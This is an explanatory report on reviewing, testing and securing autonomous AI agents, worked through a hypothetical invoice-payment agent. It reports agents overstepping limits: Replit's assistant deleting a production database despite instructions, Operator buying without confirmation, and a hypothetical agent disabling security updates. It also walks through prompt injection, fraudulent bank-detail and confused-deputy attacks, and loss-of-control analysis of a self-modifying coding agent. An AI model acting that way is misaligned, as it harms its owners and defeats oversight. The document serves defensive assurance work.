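# Architecture review, control assessment and assurance testing of autonomous AI systems

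## What is reviewed, and what does assurance mean?

Architecture review, control assessment and assurance testing are methods for judging whether an autonomous AI system will stay within the limits its owner has set. In an architecture review, people examine the system's components, connections, permissions and boundaries to judge what it could do if a part failed or was attacked. In a control assessment, they check the measures meant to restrain the system. In assurance testing, they give it tasks, faults and attacks and record what it does. Carmakers, banks and defence ministries have done comparable work on other systems for decades, but it is newer for AI agents because companies only recently began to connect language models to payment systems, customer records and email accounts.

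An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. The request covers only systems whose actions can cause lasting changes outside the system itself. An agent may have acted on a mistake before anyone notices it, whereas a person can still ignore a chatbot's bad advice.

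### The parts of an agent

An autonomous AI system has more parts than the model. The instructions are the standing text in which the deployer sets out the task and its rules. Memory carries notes from one task to the next. Tools are functions that the model can call, such as a database search or a bank transfer. Credentials are the keys and passwords that give those tools access to other systems, and they determine what the agent can reach, regardless of its instructions. Orchestration software, which NIST calls scaffolding, repeatedly passes text to the model, carries out the tool calls it returns, and feeds the results back to it. Monitors watch the run and can raise an alarm or halt it. Human supervisors approve actions, interrupt the run, and are accountable for what happened.

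The Australian Signals Directorate gives a similar inventory in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance it published in 2026 with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. The inventory covers the model, tools, data sources, memory, planning workflows and privileges. Monitors and supervisors also belong on a reviewer's list because they can fail too.

Reviewers learn little about a deployed system by testing only its model. Suppose two companies use the same model with the same instructions, but one gives it a credential that only allows it to read invoices, while the other's credential also allows it to pay them. No test of the model alone could reveal this difference, but when the model misreads a figure, the first company ends up with an incorrect note on file and the second loses money.

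Testing every part separately is not enough either. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) mapped 262 papers on the validation of agents and argue that validation should cover the trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions in a run. A test suite can exercise each tool call in isolation and still miss tools called in the wrong order, unsafe intermediate states and failed recoveries. The evidence is thinner than the number of papers suggests. The mapping counts and classifies studies without grading their quality, and 175 of the papers used simulated environments while 54 used real ones. Mirto and colleagues concede that trajectory-level evidence from deployed agents is scarce, and their case rests more on how these systems work than on measured failure rates.

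Individual incidents do suggest the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coding platform Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and how OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The paper reports that both agents had looked capable in internal assessments.

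### The invoice agent

A hypothetical company receives 1,000 supplier invoices a day by email and uses an agent to pay them. The agent reads the emails and attachments in a shared mailbox. It checks each invoice against the purchase-order database, which records what the company ordered and at what price, and the supplier register, which holds names, contacts and bank accounts. It has six tools: read an email, search purchase orders, look up a supplier, write a note to memory, send an email, and submit a payment. Its credentials let it read both databases but not change them. When it submits a payment, it fills in the amount and account number itself.

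The agent may pay an invoice of up to £5,000 without approval. Larger invoices wait in a queue until a finance clerk approves or refuses them. The company has set no daily limit on total payments. One outside firm supplies the model and another supplies the accounting software behind the payment tool. A monitor logs every tool call and sends alerts to the finance manager.

Several things could go wrong:

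- A fraudster writes in a supplier's name with "new bank details", and the agent pays the wrong account.
- An attachment contains hidden text that directs the agent to make a payment. This is prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the agent reads, so that the agent follows the attacker.
- The agent pays the same invoice twice, or pays for goods that never arrived.
- In a reply to one supplier it discloses another's prices or account number.
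- It wrongly rejects good invoices, and an unpaid supplier stops deliveries.

At high volume, even a small error rate causes regular losses. If the system makes 1,000 payments a day and gets one in a thousand wrong, it makes roughly 250 wrong payments in a working year. If every invoice were at the £5,000 limit, it could pay out £5 million in a day without human review.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario with a similar system, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts and checks its permissions only at deployment. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate because a trusted identity carried out every action. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and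 non-sensitive tasks. An agent that handles bank details and can send £5,000 to a stranger does not easily fit that advice, which is a good reason to review it closely.

### Six words for checking a system

Evaluation, audit and assurance address different questions and produce different deliverables, though people who sell or commission reviews often use the terms interchangeably.

| Activity | Question | Output | For the invoice agent |
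|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How well, or how badly, does the system perform? | Scores and observations, often with no pass mark | Share of 500 past invoices that it matches correctly |
| Testing | What does the system do under a set procedure? | A measured result | Number of payments it makes after 200 emails with false bank details |
| Inspection | Does this item, on examination, meet the requirement? | A finding on that item | A reviewer opens the credential settings and confirms that the agent cannot alter the supplier register |
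| Audit | How far does the evidence show that the system meets requirements fixed in advance? | A report with findings | An auditor compares a quarter's payments with the approval rule |
| Certification | Will an independent body state that the system meets the requirements? | A certificate with a stated scope | A certificate that covers one version of the agent and one standard |
| Assurance | Is there good reason to believe a particular claim? | Justified confidence, with its evidence | Grounds for believing that the agent pays only accounts in the register |

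ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, defines testing, inspection, audit and certification. An audit is a process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating that information objectively to determine how far the thing meets specified requirements. The requirements can come from a law, a standard or the company's own policy, but they must exist before the audit starts. Certification is a statement by a third party, a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. ISO/IEC calls a supplier's attestation about its own agent a declaration. The standard does not define "evaluation", which AI developers use for anything from a public benchmark to a private attack exercise.

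Assurance is justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true, based on evidence that others can examine. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) also uses the word for ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate" the trustworthiness of AI systems, and treats auditing as one specialism within assurance. In both senses, assurance is broader than a certificate. If a certificate's requirements leave out prompt injection, for example, a buyer can't use it to judge how a system handles hidden text in attachments. The UK government also found that technical standards for AI systems were still developing, and warned that certifying assurance processes too early could imply a consensus that does not exist. A buyer who is shown a certificate for an agent should therefore first ask which requirements it covers.

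### A control can work and still fail

An operational control is a technical or human measure that prevents, detects, stops or reverses unwanted actions while the system runs. The £5,000 approval rule is one example. Financial auditors ask two separate questions about such a rule, both set out in *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB. The first, design effectiveness, is whether the control would meet its purpose if people with the right authority and competence operated it as prescribed. The second, operating effectiveness, is whether the control worked as described over a stated period.

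The approval rule is meant to ensure that a person reviews every large payment before the agent makes it. If a fraudster sends three invoices for £4,000 each, the agent can pay the full £12,000 without review, because each invoice is below the approval threshold. An auditor would find no breach in the logs, since the agent followed the rule as written. The fault is in the design, and the company also needs something like a weekly limit per supplier.

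Suppose it adds one. The auditor then examines last quarter's payments above £5,000 and finds that the approval queue was down for two days, during which the orchestration software let payments through. The control was well designed but failed in operation. The auditor would also look at the clerk, because the PCAOB standard requires the person who performs a control to have the authority and competence to do so. A clerk who approves 300 payments in an hour is not properly reviewing them.

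A control's risk also depends on where the rule is enforced. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, provided the company's general IT controls are effective. That is reasonable for a limit in the payment software, which rejects £5,001 every time. It is much less reasonable for a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions, because an agent can disregard them, as the Replit assistant did.

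### Why older methods strain

Accountants and software engineers developed their methods for systems that mostly behave the same way each time they run. Agents often do not, because the model samples its output with some randomness and its input changes from run to run. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran each of six models ten times on each of 19 office-style tasks, for 1,140 runs in all. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same call, so any variation came from the models.

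He compared the runs in pairs. To score the similarity of two tool sequences, he counted the edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from one. For example, "search, look up, pay" and "search, pay" differ by one edit over three steps, so their similarity is 0.67. The average similarity across the pairs was 0.87. He also measured the share of arguments (the values that the agent passes to each tool) that two runs had in common, which averaged 0.69.

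Yagubyan regards most of the variation in tool-call arguments as harmless because it did not predict failure. Variation in the sequence of tools did predict failure. The more consistent half of the conditions produced 90.2% correct results, compared with 61.2% for the less consistent half. But the arguments his agents varied were things like search terms, date formats and the wording of messages. Any change to an account number is harmful, so his conclusion does not apply to payments. The study is also a preprint by one independent researcher, and it tested models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may be more consistent.

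Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that gains in capability over 24 months of releases had brought only small gains in reliability. They also show that an average success rate hides whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, which a reviewer needs to know. Their measure of outcome consistency takes *p*, the share of repeated runs of a task that succeed, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages over tasks. For example, one invoice agent might always succeed on nine kinds of invoice and always fail on the tenth, while another succeeds nine times in ten on every kind. Both are right 90% of the time, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.64. The company can send the tenth kind of invoice to a clerk and trust the first agent with the rest, but it can't separate out the second agent's failures by kind of invoice.

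With six tools and ten steps, the invoice agent has about 60 million possible tool sequences (6¹⁰), not counting the amounts, accounts and wording it can put into each call. Reviewers cannot list all the acceptable ones, so, as Mirto and colleagues point out, any rule for deciding whether a run was acceptable will be partial. Live conditions add more cases. The benchmark *ReliabilityBench* (2026) covers timeouts, rate limits, partial responses and changed data formats, which its developers say controlled benchmarks never contain. A timeout can make the invoice agent pay twice if the bank accepts a payment but the confirmation never arrives.

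Suppliers can also change components without notice. A model provider may update a model without changing its name, and tools can load new software packages while they run. Much of what connects an agent's components is ordinary language, such as tool descriptions, with no formal specification to check it against. Suppose the accounting supplier switches its payment tool from pence to pounds. The agent still sends "4850" for an invoice of £48.50, so the tool pays £4,850, which is below the approval limit. Tests run before the change would not reveal this error, even though they were accurate at the time.

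Little of this is wholly new. Mirto and colleagues keep component tests, interface checks and change control for the parts where behaviour is stable, and acknowledge that engineers have long tested concurrent software that behaves differently from run to run. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to the NIST notice that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting for agents. That is the opinion of those who chose to reply, though it fits the examples above. A fixed limit in payment software is as easy to test as ever, and the difficulty lies in what the agent does around it.

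### The order of a review

A full review starts by setting the scope, which covers the version of the system, its task, and the claims about it that need support. Reviewers list the parts and permissions, examine the architecture, and look for hazards in how components interact. They check the design of the controls, then their operation, and test the agent's behaviour. They set out the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links the evidence to the claims. A named person then decides whether to deploy the system and accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after controls. The review reopens when a reassessment trigger occurs. A trigger is a change or event, named in advance, after which earlier assurance no longer counts until someone has checked it again.

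## How do reviewers judge an agent's architecture?

A language model will sometimes misread an invoice or follow a stranger's instructions, and in an architecture review, the reviewer examines how far the damage could spread when it does. The reviewer doesn't have to estimate how likely a part is to fail or come under attack. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, argues that an agent's reliability depends mainly on its architecture, and that a reliable agent is one whose failures stay within known bounds.

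### Components and identities

Reviewers start by listing the agent's parts and recording who supplies each one, who can change it and which account it uses to reach other systems. The running configuration is a better guide than the design document, because teams add tools without updating the document.

Comparing the list of an agent's parts with a reference design helps reviewers see which parts are missing. Nowaczyk's design includes a planner, a router that maps the plan to permitted tools, an execution gateway that checks every call before it runs, and a verifier that compares proposals with rules and known hazards. In the invoice agent, the model makes the plan and fills in the payment, and the orchestration software passes the call straight to the payment tool. No component checks whether the account number belongs to the supplier.

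Each identity needs the same attention. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to give every agent its own identity and its own keys, keep a register of approved agents, and reject any key not on it. Suppose the invoice agent uses the finance department's shared service account. Nobody can tell from the accounting logs which payments came from the agent and which came from the payroll program, and if the key leaks, the company can't cancel it without stopping payroll. The remedy is a separate account for the agent, with credentials that expire when each job ends.

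### Data flows and trust boundaries

Next the reviewer draws a data-flow diagram, which shows where information enters the system, which parts handle it and where it can leave. For the invoice agent, a simple version looks like this:

```
supplier emails    -->  |         |  -->  payment tool    -->  accounting software
purchase orders    -->  |  model  |
supplier register  -->  |         |  -->  outgoing email  -->  any address
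memory notes      <-->  |         |
```

Reviewers can usefully trace a single value through the diagram, such as a supplier's bank account number. The number can come from the supplier register, which the company maintains, or from an email, which anyone can send. Both end up in the text the model works from, and the model copies one of them into the payment call. The payment tool receives the number with no record of its origin. Memory can cause the same problem later. If the agent reads in an email today that a supplier has changed banks and saves a note of it, the note will look like the company's own record next week.

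A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts that the company trusts to different degrees. The invoice agent has trust boundaries where emails reach the model, where the model calls the payment tool, and where the model reads old notes from memory. There are others between the agent and the clerk who approves its larger payments, and between the company and its two outside suppliers.

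Some boundaries are easier to guard than others. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, points out that an agent cannot tell from text alone whether an adversary wrote it. The company therefore can't rely on the model to guard the boundary with the mailbox, but it can guard the one with the payment tool, because ordinary software can compare a payment with the register.

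### Tools and permissions

Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the access its task needs. To apply it, the reviewer compares what each tool can do with what the task requires.

| Tool | What it can do now | What the job needs | Narrower permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an email | Open any message in the shared mailbox | The invoice in hand | One message per job |
| Search purchase orders | Read every order and price | Orders from this supplier | Results for one supplier only |
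| Look up a supplier | Read every contact and bank account | Confirmation that the supplier exists | A supplier number, without bank details |
| Write a note to memory | Store any text | Invoice number, date and status | Fixed fields, no free text |
| Send an email | Write anything to any address | Standard queries to known suppliers | Registered addresses and set templates |
| Submit a payment | Pay any account up to £5,000, any number of times | Pay a matched invoice once | The tool accepts an invoice number and a supplier number |

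The change to the payment tool matters most. The model would still choose which invoice to pay, but ordinary code would fetch the account from the register, check the amount against the order and block a second payment. Removing bank details from the supplier look-up also helps, since the agent can't disclose an account number it never receives.

### The worst reachable outcome

The reviewer then assumes that an attacker controls one part at a time and follows its permissions to the worst result. With the invoice agent's current permissions:

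- A supplier's email can steer the model through hidden text, so its author can reach everything the model can reach.
- The model can pay any account up to £5,000 at a time, and a hijacked agent doesn't need an invoice for each payment. It can keep paying until the bank account is empty or someone stops it.
- A false note in memory about one supplier's bank account can divert every later payment to that supplier, even after the company has deleted the original email.
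- A thief with the payment credential can bypass the model and its instructions altogether. If the accounting software enforces the £5,000 limit, the limit still holds. If only the orchestration software enforces it, the thief avoids that too.
- An attacker who can alter the monitor's logs can hide any of these. The agencies advise companies to give agents no write access to logs.

This exercise helps reviewers rank the changes. A daily cap inside the accounting software moves near the top because it limits the loss whichever part of the agent fails.

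### The agencies' five groups of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups. A reviewer can use these groups to check for kinds of failure that the exercise missed.

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job requires, or when someone steals or imitates its identity. One of the agencies' examples is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings.
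- Design and configuration risks come from the way a company sets the system up, for instance with an outside component that nobody vetted.
- Behaviour risks cover actions that the owner didn't intend. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, as when one agent invents a result and the next accepts it as fact.
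- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct why something happened. Several agents may each contribute to a payment decision, for example, and each keep only part of the record.

The groups overlap. For example, under behaviour, the agencies describe an insider who asks an update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, so the remedy is to narrow those permissions.

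In discussing privilege, they describe the procurement scenario, in which an attacker approves payments through a trusted agent, as a case of the "confused deputy", where someone with little authority gets a more powerful party to act for them. A fraudster can't log in to the company's accounting software but can email an agent that has access to it. When the agent requests a payment, the software checks who sent the request and correctly identifies the invoice agent, so stronger passwords would not help. The software also has to check the payment itself, including whether the supplier, order and account match.

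### Permissions checked only at start-up

The agencies illustrate design risk with a company whose agent sorts customer support tickets. The company adds an outside scheduling component and grants the component broad access at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent still relies on those earlier authorisations, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

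The invoice agent could fail the same way without an attacker inside the system. At nine it starts up and gets permission to pay every registered supplier. At eleven the fraud team suspends one of them. If the software checks permissions only at start-up, the agent can still pay that supplier at noon. The agencies therefore recommend checking permissions again for every request.

Even a fresh check leaves a gap between approval and action. If a clerk approves an £8,000 invoice and the queue records only "invoice 1187 approved", the agent could then submit the payment with a different account number. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) closes this gap by tying each approval to one exact request. A trusted gateway writes out the full request in a fixed form, including the recipient and the document version, and computes a code from it with a secret key. A policy engine approves only that code.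 A separate executor, the only part that can carry out the action, recomputes the code and blocks the action if any detail has changed, or if the approval is old or already used.

In Ma and Schmid's main test, 4 of 629 attacks still succeeded, all through actions that the policy allowed. Their method can ensure that the company makes the payment it approved, but it can't check whether the approval was right.

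### What threat lists can and cannot find

Reviewers also work from published lists of threats. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, publishes one for language-model applications and another for agentic applications. MITRE ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI systems.

The reviewer checks each entry on the list against each trust boundary and records whether it applies and what would stop it. Prompt injection, for example, clearly applies where emails reach the model. Working through the list also leads the reviewer to check places that looked safe, such as the supplier register. Whether prompt injection applies there depends on who can edit the register. If suppliers update their own contact details through a web form, a stranger's text can reach the model from there too.

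The agencies recommend both OWASP and ATLAS for this work, but warn that OWASP's language-model list and ATLAS focus on weaknesses in language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. OWASP's agentic list, which the agencies include in their further reading, covers agents directly. No general list will contain a particular company's rules. For example, a fraudster can split a bill to stay under the approval threshold without any technical attack, and only someone who knows about the threshold would think to look for this. Hazards that arise between components that each work correctly require a different method.

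Reviewers can find some of what the lists leave out by asking plain questions about the system. Writers at Data Protection Report, a legal blog, suggest asking what the company trusts each component to do, what the component must not do, and how the system enforces the answers. The last question matters most for the invoice agent's payment limit, because writing the limit in the agent's instructions doesn't enforce it.

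### Designs that limit prompt injection

Filters for suspicious text can make prompt injection harder, but they can't guarantee to stop it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose limiting what a successful injection can do. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each of their six patterns restricts what the agent can do.

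In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. In plan-then-execute, the agent settles its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. An email can't add a payment to that list, but it can still change the amount or the account in a payment already on it. The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model, which may return only an answer too limited to contain an instruction, such as yes or no. If the task is to find this month's invoices, a malicious file can at worst be wrongly included. Context minimisation removes the user's request before the model writes its answer, which helps against malicious instructions in the request but not against those in a document such as an invoice.

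The other two patterns are the dual-model design, in which the model that reads untrusted text has no tools, and code-then-execute, in which the agent writes a program before it acts. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, combines them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Applied to the invoice agent, it would run as follows:

1. A privileged model receives the company's request to process a particular message and writes a short program of tool calls. It never reads the message.
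2. A quarantined model reads the message and extracts the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in code inspects the tags. It can allow a payment to an account number from the register and refuse one from an email.

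The "new bank details" fraud now fails even if the quarantined model accepts the new details as genuine. But the amount still has to come from the email, so a fraudulent supplier could inflate a bill up to the policy's limit for that order.

Another limit of CaMeL is that its policies examine one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally express a rule such as "every invoice must end in payment, refusal or referral to a clerk". Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks the whole plan against such rules before any tool runs, though it may reject some safe plans. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of Python, the programming language CaMeL uses, make strong guarantees about information flow difficult.

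### What the protection costs

Accounts of CaMeL's cost in usefulness differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits it with "comparable task performance" on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks with planted attacks. Several later tests found a much larger loss:

- Ma and Schmid ran 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. The undefended agent completed 68 of them and the agent with CaMeL 29, although CaMeL did stop all 629 attacks in a separate set.
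- Ma and colleagues compared ten defences on AgentDojo. CaMeL protected best overall, but it also lost the most usefulness on four of five models.
- In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which used newly generated test cases, usefulness with CaMeL was 27.5%. With a filter called PromptArmor it was 90%, though more attacks got through.
- *INFUSE* (2026) found a smaller loss of usefulness from a CaMeL-style control, but no clear reduction in attacks. Its authors limit that conclusion to their own adaptation of the design.

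These tests don't settle how much usefulness an invoice department would lose by adopting CaMeL. Ma and Schmid were testing rivals to their own design, and they used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that may struggle to write a correct program at the first attempt. A better model may not be enough, since *The Devil is in the Context* used a recent one and still found low usefulness. But benchmark agents have to plan for many different requests, and invoice processing is much the same job 1,000 times a day. Engineers could write the plan once and test it thoroughly, so the loss should be smaller. The company would need to test the system on its own past invoices to confirm that.

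Such a trial should also measure usefulness on invoices without attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo case in which the attack overwrites the bill the agent has to pay. The agent then can't finish the job even if it ignores the attack, so the defence appears less useful than it is.

Tracking where data came from can reduce performance less than CaMeL did. Ma and colleagues also tested ROPE, which accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace that value to the user. ROPE lost at most 7 percentage points on AgentDojo. Four of the benchmark's six authors also designed ROPE, so an independent test would carry more weight.

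### Separating three powers

A simpler rule forbids any single agent from combining untrusted input, access to sensitive data and the ability to act on the outside world. The invoice agent currently has all three, since it reads emails from strangers, sees prices and bank details, and sends money.

The company could split the agent in two. One component would read the email and fill in a form, with no access to the databases or the payment tool. A second would match the form to an order and pay, without seeing the email. The agencies recommend a similar division into "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" roles. The split works only if the form's fields are limited to items such as a number, a date or a supplier from a fixed list, because a free-text comments box would carry an attacker's instructions to the component that pays.

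Under this rule, a clerk has to handle unusual invoices. For example, a supplier may write that it has deducted a £200 credit from last month, and the form has no place for that. If 50 invoices a day need a clerk for such reasons and each takes five minutes, the rule adds about four hours of work a day. None of the CaMeL tests measured this rule, so the company would have to count its own exceptions.

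### Fixed workflows or free tool choice

The same trade-off appears in the broader decision of whether engineers or the model should choose the next step. In a fixed workflow, engineers write the sequence in code and the model handles only certain tasks within it, such as reading a PDF. With free tool choice, the model decides at each step which tool to call.

Data Protection Report argues for fixed workflows on the grounds that a model's answers vary, so a harmful tool call will eventually occur if those answers alone decide which tools run. It compares the workflow code to a modern airliner's control system, which leaves the pilot room for judgement but resists manoeuvres that would stall the aircraft. It offers no measurements, but the argument suits invoice payment, where the steps rarely change and a wrong payment may be impossible to recover. A fixed workflow is also easier to review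 because the reviewer can read every permitted path.

The case for letting an agent choose its own steps is strongest when each step depends on what the last one found. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer's desktop. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. An engineer would find it hard to foresee so many paths.

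Restrictions that work well on predictable tasks can also fail on open-ended ones. Ma and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that limits an agent's tool calls to those its policy permits. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points. On *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark built to test whether defended agents remain usable on more open-ended work, it reduced the share from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini.

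The invoice company can use both approaches. Payment should follow a fixed workflow. When an invoice doesn't match its order, an agent could search freely through past orders and correspondence to find out why, provided that it has read-only access and its output goes to a clerk. The clerk should treat the agent's explanation with caution, since a supplier's email may have influenced it.

### What makes a finding

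A review should produce findings that someone can act on. "The agent is vulnerable to prompt injection" is true of most agents and gives the engineers nothing specific to change. A usable finding names the boundary, the failure that can occur there, its consequence and the required change. For the invoice agent, the most serious would include these:

| Boundary | Failure | Consequence | Required change |
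|---|---|---|---|
| Model to payment tool | The tool accepts an account number taken from an email | One email can divert £5,000, and repeated calls can empty the account | The tool takes the account from the register, and the accounting software enforces a daily cap |
| Approval queue to payment tool | The approval covers the invoice but not the account or amount | The agent can change the payee after the clerk has approved | Each approval covers one exact payment and expires after use |
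| Memory to model | The agent stores free text from emails | One false note can divert a supplier's later payments | Notes contain only fixed fields and no bank details |

The reviewer should word the required change so that a tester can check it later, for example by submitting an account number that isn't in the register and confirming that the software refuses it. The reviewer also has to look for other routes to the same action. Ma and Schmid warn that their guarantees no longer apply if any tool can act without going through the executor. If an old payment script still has a key to the accounting software, an attacker could use the script instead, however well the company has secured the agent.

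## How do reviewers find hazards that arise between components?

A system can cause harm even when every component meets its specification. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft whose sensors and software both worked as designed. The software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. The sensors also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers could expect this, but the software requirements didn't mention it, so the software treated the signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

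The invoice agent could pay a supplier twice in much the same way. Suppose the accounting software collects payments during the day and sends them to the bank overnight. The purchase-order database marks an order as paid only when the bank confirms the payment. A supplier emails an invoice at ten in the morning, hears nothing, and sends it again at three. The agent looks up the order, finds it unpaid and submits a second payment. Every component would pass its own tests, but the agent needs a record of payments in progress, and the database includes only confirmed ones.

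*STPA Primer* calls losses like these "component interaction accidents" to distinguish them from accidents in which a part fails. Leveson and Thomas argue that engineers can analyse parts separately only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and don't feed back into one another. An agent meets none of these conditions, because its actions depend on text from other components and on its own earlier notes.

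### Losses, hazards and control

Analysts can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards that arise between components. They decide which losses matter, map who controls what, look for commands that would be unsafe, and work out how each one could happen.

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the invoice company, these include losing money, losing a supplier and leaking confidential data. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The invoice system has at least three:

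- H1: The company pays money it doesn't owe, or pays the wrong account.
- H2: A valid invoice is still unpaid after its due date.
- H3: One supplier's prices or bank details reach another supplier.

"The model misreads an invoice" doesn't belong on this list because it is only one possible cause of H1. Leveson and Thomas leave causes out at this stage because analysts who start from one cause can easily overlook others.

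Next, the analysts draw a control structure, which records who can give commands to whom and what information comes back. The data-flow diagram in an architecture review shows where data travels, but not who can give commands.

| Controller | Commands | What it controls | Information it gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Set limits, halt | The agent | Alerts from the monitor |
| Finance clerk | Approve, refuse | The agent's larger payments | Invoices in the queue |
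| Invoice agent | Release payment | The accounting software | Order status, supplier details |
| Accounting software | Send money | The company's bank account | The bank's confirmation |

The company wants the agent to pay only for goods that have arrived, but nothing in the table's last column concerns deliveries. The purchase-order database shows what the company ordered, but the agent has no tool for checking what reached the warehouse, and a better model wouldn't solve this.

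### Four ways to release a payment unsafely

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types, and the analysts check every command in the control structure against each of them. For "release payment", the results include these:

| How the command becomes unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | The agent doesn't release payment for a valid invoice that is due today | H2 |
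| It is given when it should not be | The agent releases payment for an order that the company has already paid in full | H1 |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent releases an £8,000 payment before the clerk has decided on it | H1 |
| It lasts too long or too short | A standing authorisation to pay rent continues after the lease ends, or lapses while the lease still runs | H1 or H2 |

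Duration matters only for commands that stay in force for a time, so the example uses a standing authorisation rather than a single payment.

A command can also be the right one but carry the wrong values. Leveson and Thomas classify this as giving a command that should not be given, and tell analysts to ask whether a quantity could be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. For a payment, the direction is the account it goes to. This check would catch both a payment of £4,850 for a £48.50 invoice and the "new bank details" fraud.

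In each entry, the analysts describe the actual conditions and leave out how the controller represented them. For example, they write "The agent releases payment for an order that the company has already paid in full." They don't add "because the database shows the order as unpaid", since that would restrict the entry to one cause. They also keep an entry on the list even when a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may fail.

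### From an unsafe command to a test

The analysts then look for causal scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could occur. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces the lander's crash this way. Vibration in the legs produced a false signal, the software recorded its state as "on the ground", and it issued the shutdown command based on that record.

The invoice agent could pay for the same order twice for several reasons:

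- Its information is out of date, because the database updates only after the overnight bank run.
- Its instructions are wrong. They tell it to pay any invoice with a new number, and the supplier's reminder has one.
- Another controller misleads it, as when a clerk approves two copies of one invoice.
- The agent submits a single payment, but the accounting software crashes overnight and sends the batch again when it restarts.

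Leveson and Thomas account for attacks by having analysts ask how an adversary could forge, alter, block or read the information at each point. The same analysis therefore covers prompt injection, which is another way for false information to reach the agent.

To get a requirement, the analysts reverse the unsafe action, so that the agent must not pay for an order that the company has already paid in full. The wording needs care. Large orders often arrive in several deliveries with an invoice for each, and a rule that allowed one payment per order would leave valid invoices unpaid, which is H2. A better version is:

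> The accounting software must refuse any payment that would bring the total paid and pending on an order above the value of the goods received.

A tester can check this by setting up a £3,000 order, recording the goods as received, and submitting the invoice twice before the overnight bank run. The software should refuse the second payment. She then sets up a £3,000 order that arrives in two equal deliveries, and confirms that the software pays two invoices of £1,500 and refuses a third. Finally, she submits two copies of an invoice at the same moment, in case the software checks both before recording either. To meet the requirement, the company must also connect its delivery records, which closes the gap in the control structure.

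### A coding agent inside an AI company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, that lets its own coding agent change its software. Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably restrict, audit, reverse or halt those changes in time to prevent serious harm. The STPA model has three controllers, a safety oversight function, a software engineer and the coding agent, which all act on the company's codebase.

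One unsafe control action they found is a shutdown command that arrives after the agent has produced something harmful. A slow decision procedure or a warning waiting in a queue could cause this, even though no component has broken. The invoice company could also halt its agent too late. If a hijacked agent pays out £5,000 every ten seconds and the finance manager takes half an hour to act on an alert, the company loses £900,000 before the halt takes effect.

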